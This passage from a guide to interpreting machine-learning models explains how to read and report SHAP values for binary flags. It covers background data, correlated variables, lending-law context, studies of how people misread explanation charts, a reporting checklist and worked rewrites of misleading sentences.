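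Suppose a score is the sum of points for income and credit history, and an applicant with 30 and 20 points is refused.

| Background | Average points, income | Average points, history | SHAP value, income | SHAP value, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | 28 | −10 | −8 |
| Approved applicants | 42 | 36 | −12 | −16 |

Income is the main reason in the first comparison and credit history in the second. Approved applicants are arguably the better comparison for someone who wants to know why they were refused. Whichever background the lender chooses, it should use the same one for everyone and record the choice.

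When variables are correlated, the main reason for a refusal can also depend on the random seed. Caraker and colleagues give the example of income and debt-to-income ratio, and recommend averaging over 25 models and citing the two variables jointly. The joint statement is more stable, but the lender refused the applicant using one model. If that model relied almost entirely on income, a notice that gave equal weight to the ratio would misstate the reason. The lender could instead make its decisions with the averaged ensemble, so that the decision and the explanation came from the same source.

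Under the separate doctrine of disparate impact, a rule that doesn't mention a protected group can still be unlawful if it disadvantages the group and the organisation can't justify it. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment statute in 1991, but its use elsewhere is less settled. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and later that year the federal consumer finance regulator proposed removing the doctrine from Regulation B. A lender should therefore check the current rule before deciding what it has to prove.

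A disparate-impact case starts with outcomes, such as each group's approval rate, which a SHAP ranking doesn't measure. The group-gap decomposition helps at the next stage by identifying the variables that the organisation will have to justify or replace. It can't establish that a variable is necessary, which requires evidence about the job or the loan and a comparison with alternative models. In Alcarva's results, for example, reweighting the training data raised the disparate-impact ratio to 0.85. It also took 1.1 percentage points off the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. A lender with such an alternative would find it harder to defend a model with a ratio of 0.67, however sensible its top-ranked variables looked.

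## How to report the finding

An analyst who knows why a flag ranks high still has to explain it to people who won't repeat the checks. Readers often draw unsupported conclusions from SHAP charts, so the analyst should state the right conclusion in words.

### How people misread SHAP output

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model of census incomes that contained six common problems, such as two columns that recorded the same information about education. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a tool for additive models like those described earlier. On average, the 11 participants found 2.5 of the six problems, and only three noticed the duplicated education column. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

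The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the variable names rearranged, so that the least important variables appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the others but rated it about as ready for deployment. Across both tools, only 1.9% could accurately explain the score axis on charts that ranked variables for the whole model, and 48% didn't understand it at all. Many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions. SHAP users read their charts less accurately than users of the other tool.

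Newer studies have tested people with less training. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Four thought the sign and size of a SHAP value showed how changing the variable would affect the prediction. One said of variables with negative SHAP values that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Showing participants other kinds of explanation alongside the SHAP chart didn't reliably correct such mistakes.

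In a larger online study of 316 people, half saw SHAP charts for individual applicants. Some test questions could not be answered from the chart, and the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". The comparison group had the chart and a brief note about what it showed. The other two groups could also question a chatbot while learning, but not during the test.

| Help while learning | Correct when the chart had the answer | Correct when it didn't |
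|---|---|---|
| Brief note only | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that explained what the chart can't show | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also supplied an explanation with the answer | 80.4% | 65.7% |

The chatbot groups also did better on questions that the chart could answer, so they hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell". Reports may work differently from chatbots, but the result suggests that a warning works better when it comes with the missing answer. For a flag, this means printing the contrasts beside the ranking.

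Readers are also poor judges of their own understanding. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) surveyed 818 people, mostly non-experts, about models that recommended loans. Among the 438 who saw one of six existing types of chart, perceived and actual understanding of the model had a correlation of only 0.33.

Readers' comprehension scores averaged 23.9 for charts of how the prediction changes when one input changes, and 39.7 for a SHAP waterfall plot. For a flag, the first kind of chart shows the contrast. Part of the gap arose because readers were tested on which variables had the most influence, which the SHAP plot shows directly. Still, readers did better with charts that gave the size and direction of each effect than with charts from which they had to infer them. It is therefore safer to report a contrast as a number in a sentence than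 as a line on a plot.

Explanations don't guarantee better decisions, even from experienced professionals. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Each participant reviewed cases with and without explanations, which came from eight versions of Shapley values. None improved performance, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. An analyst therefore can't take readers' confidence as a sign that an explanation helped them decide better.

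### What each pattern allows an analyst to say

The table matches the patterns from the earlier checks with wording for a report. The figures are invented.

| Pattern | Evidence required | Justified sentence | Common but unjustified sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable direction | Nearly all contrasts that are large enough to matter have the same sign, and retraining doesn't change this. | "With its other inputs fixed, the model predicts more absence for agency staff in 98% of cases, usually by 3 to 5 days." | "Agency work causes about 4 extra days of absence." |
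| Reversal across a named context | On held-out cases, the average contrasts have opposite signs in the two contexts, and grouping by context removes most of their variance. | "The model predicts more absence for agency staff at the northern plant and less at the southern plant." | "Agency status raises predicted absence." |
| Stand-in for a measured variable | Another variable predicts the flag, and the flag's contrast almost disappears once the model includes that variable. | "The first model used agency status as a substitute for night work. Adding shift records reduced the contrast from 6 days to 0." | "Agency status matters in its own right." |
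| Suspected stand-in for an unmeasured variable | The contrast remains after adding the recorded drivers, and people who know the business can name a plausible driver that the data lack. | "Night work could explain some or all of this difference, but the data do not include it." | "The difference remains after adjustment, so agency status must be responsible." |
| Correction of another variable's error | The flag has little association with the outcome, the model predicts worse without it, and a separate test confirms the error. | "The model subtracts 4 from readings at flagged sites because their devices read 4 too high." | "Patients at flagged sites have lower outcomes." |
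| Unstable rank | The flag's rank varies between models trained on different samples of rows, even though the analyst explains the same cases each time. | "The flag ranked between second and ninth in 25 retrained models and often swapped places with the invoice flag." | "Agency status is the second most important variable." |

A flag can match several rows. The flag in the earlier two-plant example showed a reversal and was a proxy for an unrecorded night rota, so the report would need both sentences. If the evidence for every row is incomplete, the analyst can still report how far the flag moves predictions on average and say that the direction of its effect is unknown.

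The analyst can say that the model predicts as well without the contract flag once it includes shift records. The analyst can't conclude from this that contracts have no effect, because they may determine who works nights.

Causal wording is a common problem in published work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several unsupported claims from applied papers, including the claim that raising a variable by one unit would change the prediction by its SHAP value. This is wrong even for a yes/no variable. In the earlier example, agency status added 4 days, but an agency worker's SHAP value was 3.2.

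*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a 2026 study of live births after fertility treatment, is worded more carefully. It warns against reading the high SHAP importance of embryo quality or a woman's age as evidence that changing it would change the chance of a live birth, and notes that several predictors are correlated. A caveat like this rules out a causal reading, but readers of a report on a flag would still need to know whether the flag's effect reverses.

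### The reporting checklist

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, by Sarpong and Commey (July 2026), lists ten items that any study using SHAP or a similar method should report. They offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Items 1–3 define the question, 4–7 the method and 8–10 the evidence. The right-hand column gives invented entries for the employer's model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
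| 1. Model, training data and output | Boosted trees trained on staff records, predicting days of absence a year |
| 2. Definition and grouping of variables, and how the chart displays them | One agency flag, with bars showing mean absolute values |
| 3. Background data | The whole workforce |
| 4. Value function | Interventional |
| 5. How the software covers the sets of known variables | TreeExplainer's exact algorithm |
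| 6. Mathematical guarantees | SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | No sampling of background rows |
| 8. Sanity check | The flag's bar almost vanishes when the model learns from shuffled outcomes |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Typical error rises from 8.0 to 8.2 days without the flag, and small changes in age barely alter the SHAP values |
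| 10. Known weaknesses that apply | Agency status is correlated with job type |

The fourth item is essential because the Shapley formula can give a different result for each value function. Sarpong and Commey call a SHAP value without a stated value function "an underdetermined quantity". In the night-work example, the agency flag's bar was 0 under interventional SHAP and 1.5 days under conditional SHAP, with the same model and data. Someone who read only "1.5 days" couldn't tell whether the model used the flag.

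Naming SHAP, or even the software, isn't enough to establish whether the values are conditional or interventional. *Association between clinical characteristics within 6 h of ICU admission*, a 2026 study of sepsis patients, describes SHAP as calculating each variable's "marginal contribution" to the output. That phrase refers to the change in output when a variable is added to those already known, so it fits both versions.

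A completed checklist can still leave gaps. Sarpong and Commey illustrate their checklist with a credit-risk model explained by interventional TreeSHAP, using 1,000 reference rows. Their entry for item 7 is "no sampling error", but a different sample of 1,000 rows would give slightly different values. Item 9 asks for measures of both faithfulness and stability, but they report only faithfulness. Their faithfulness measure also adds random noise to the inputs, which would give a flag meaningless values such as 0.07, so switching the flag is a better test.

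### What to add for a flag

**Group share.** The report should give the group's share of both the background data and the explained cases. If the two shares are equal and the flag doesn't interact with other variables, readers can then work out the flag's contrast from its bar. A bar of 1.28 days for a group that makes up 20% of the workforce implies a contrast of 1.28/(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4 days.

For each context, the report should give the signed average contrast, its range and the numbers of members and non-members. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows why a plot of SHAP values isn't enough. In one example, the SHAP values for age rise with age among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. But if the patient's age alone increases, the predicted risk of heart disease falls, because the SHAP values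 of the patient's other variables change too.

Günther and colleagues want the provider of an explanation to state which readings are valid, instead of expecting the user to know. They propose an "explanation card" that also plots the largest and smallest changes in prediction among similar patients. If the two lines are far apart, the card includes a warning to the doctor not to read the SHAP plot as the effect of age. For a flag, the equivalent is the range of contrasts.

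**Correlated variables.** The analyst should report which variables best predict the flag, how much of its variance they explain, and how many cases have the rarest combination. Readers can then judge how much the SHAP values depend on combinations that barely occur in the data. The analyst should also report any grouping of these variables.

The stability measures in the checklist test small changes to a model's inputs, not retraining, so the report should also give the number of retrained models, what changed between them, the range of the flag's ranks and how often its contrast changed sign. Even 25 runs without a sign change leave some doubt. If the sign reversed in 11% of all retrained models, a set of 25 would include no reversals about one time in twenty.

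### Rewriting a misleading sentence

Suppose a draft report includes the sentence "Group membership is the second most important driver of the outcome." "Driver" implies a cause, and "the outcome" should be "the model's predictions". The rank may depend on the value function, the background data and the training run. The sentence also omits whether group membership raises or lowers the predictions, so readers will probably assume one or the other.

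For the employer's agency flag, an accurate version could read as follows. All the figures are invented.

> Agency status has the second-largest mean absolute SHAP value in our model of annual absence, at 0.70 days. We used interventional SHAP with the whole workforce, 20% of it agency staff, as background data. With other inputs fixed, the model predicts 5 more days of absence for agency staff than for permanent staff at the northern plant, where 60% of employees work, and 2.5 fewer at the southern plant. Among 1,000 workers outside the training data, agency staff took 5.4 more days at the northern plant and 3.1 fewer at the southern plant, with standard errors of about 1.0 and 1.3 days. In 25 retrained models, agency status ranked between second and fourth, and the average predicted difference at each plant never changed sign. We have no records of night work. Managers say that agency staff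 are more likely than permanent staff to work nights at the northern plant and less likely at the southern plant, so night work may explain both differences. These results do not show that changing a worker's contract would change their absence.

The contrasts are the most important figures in this paragraph because a reader who had only the bar and the group share would calculate an effect of 0.70/0.32 = 2.2 days, which is wrong at both plants. If there is room for only one sentence, it could be: "The model predicts more absence for agency staff at the northern plant and less at the southern plant, possibly because of night work, which we did not record."
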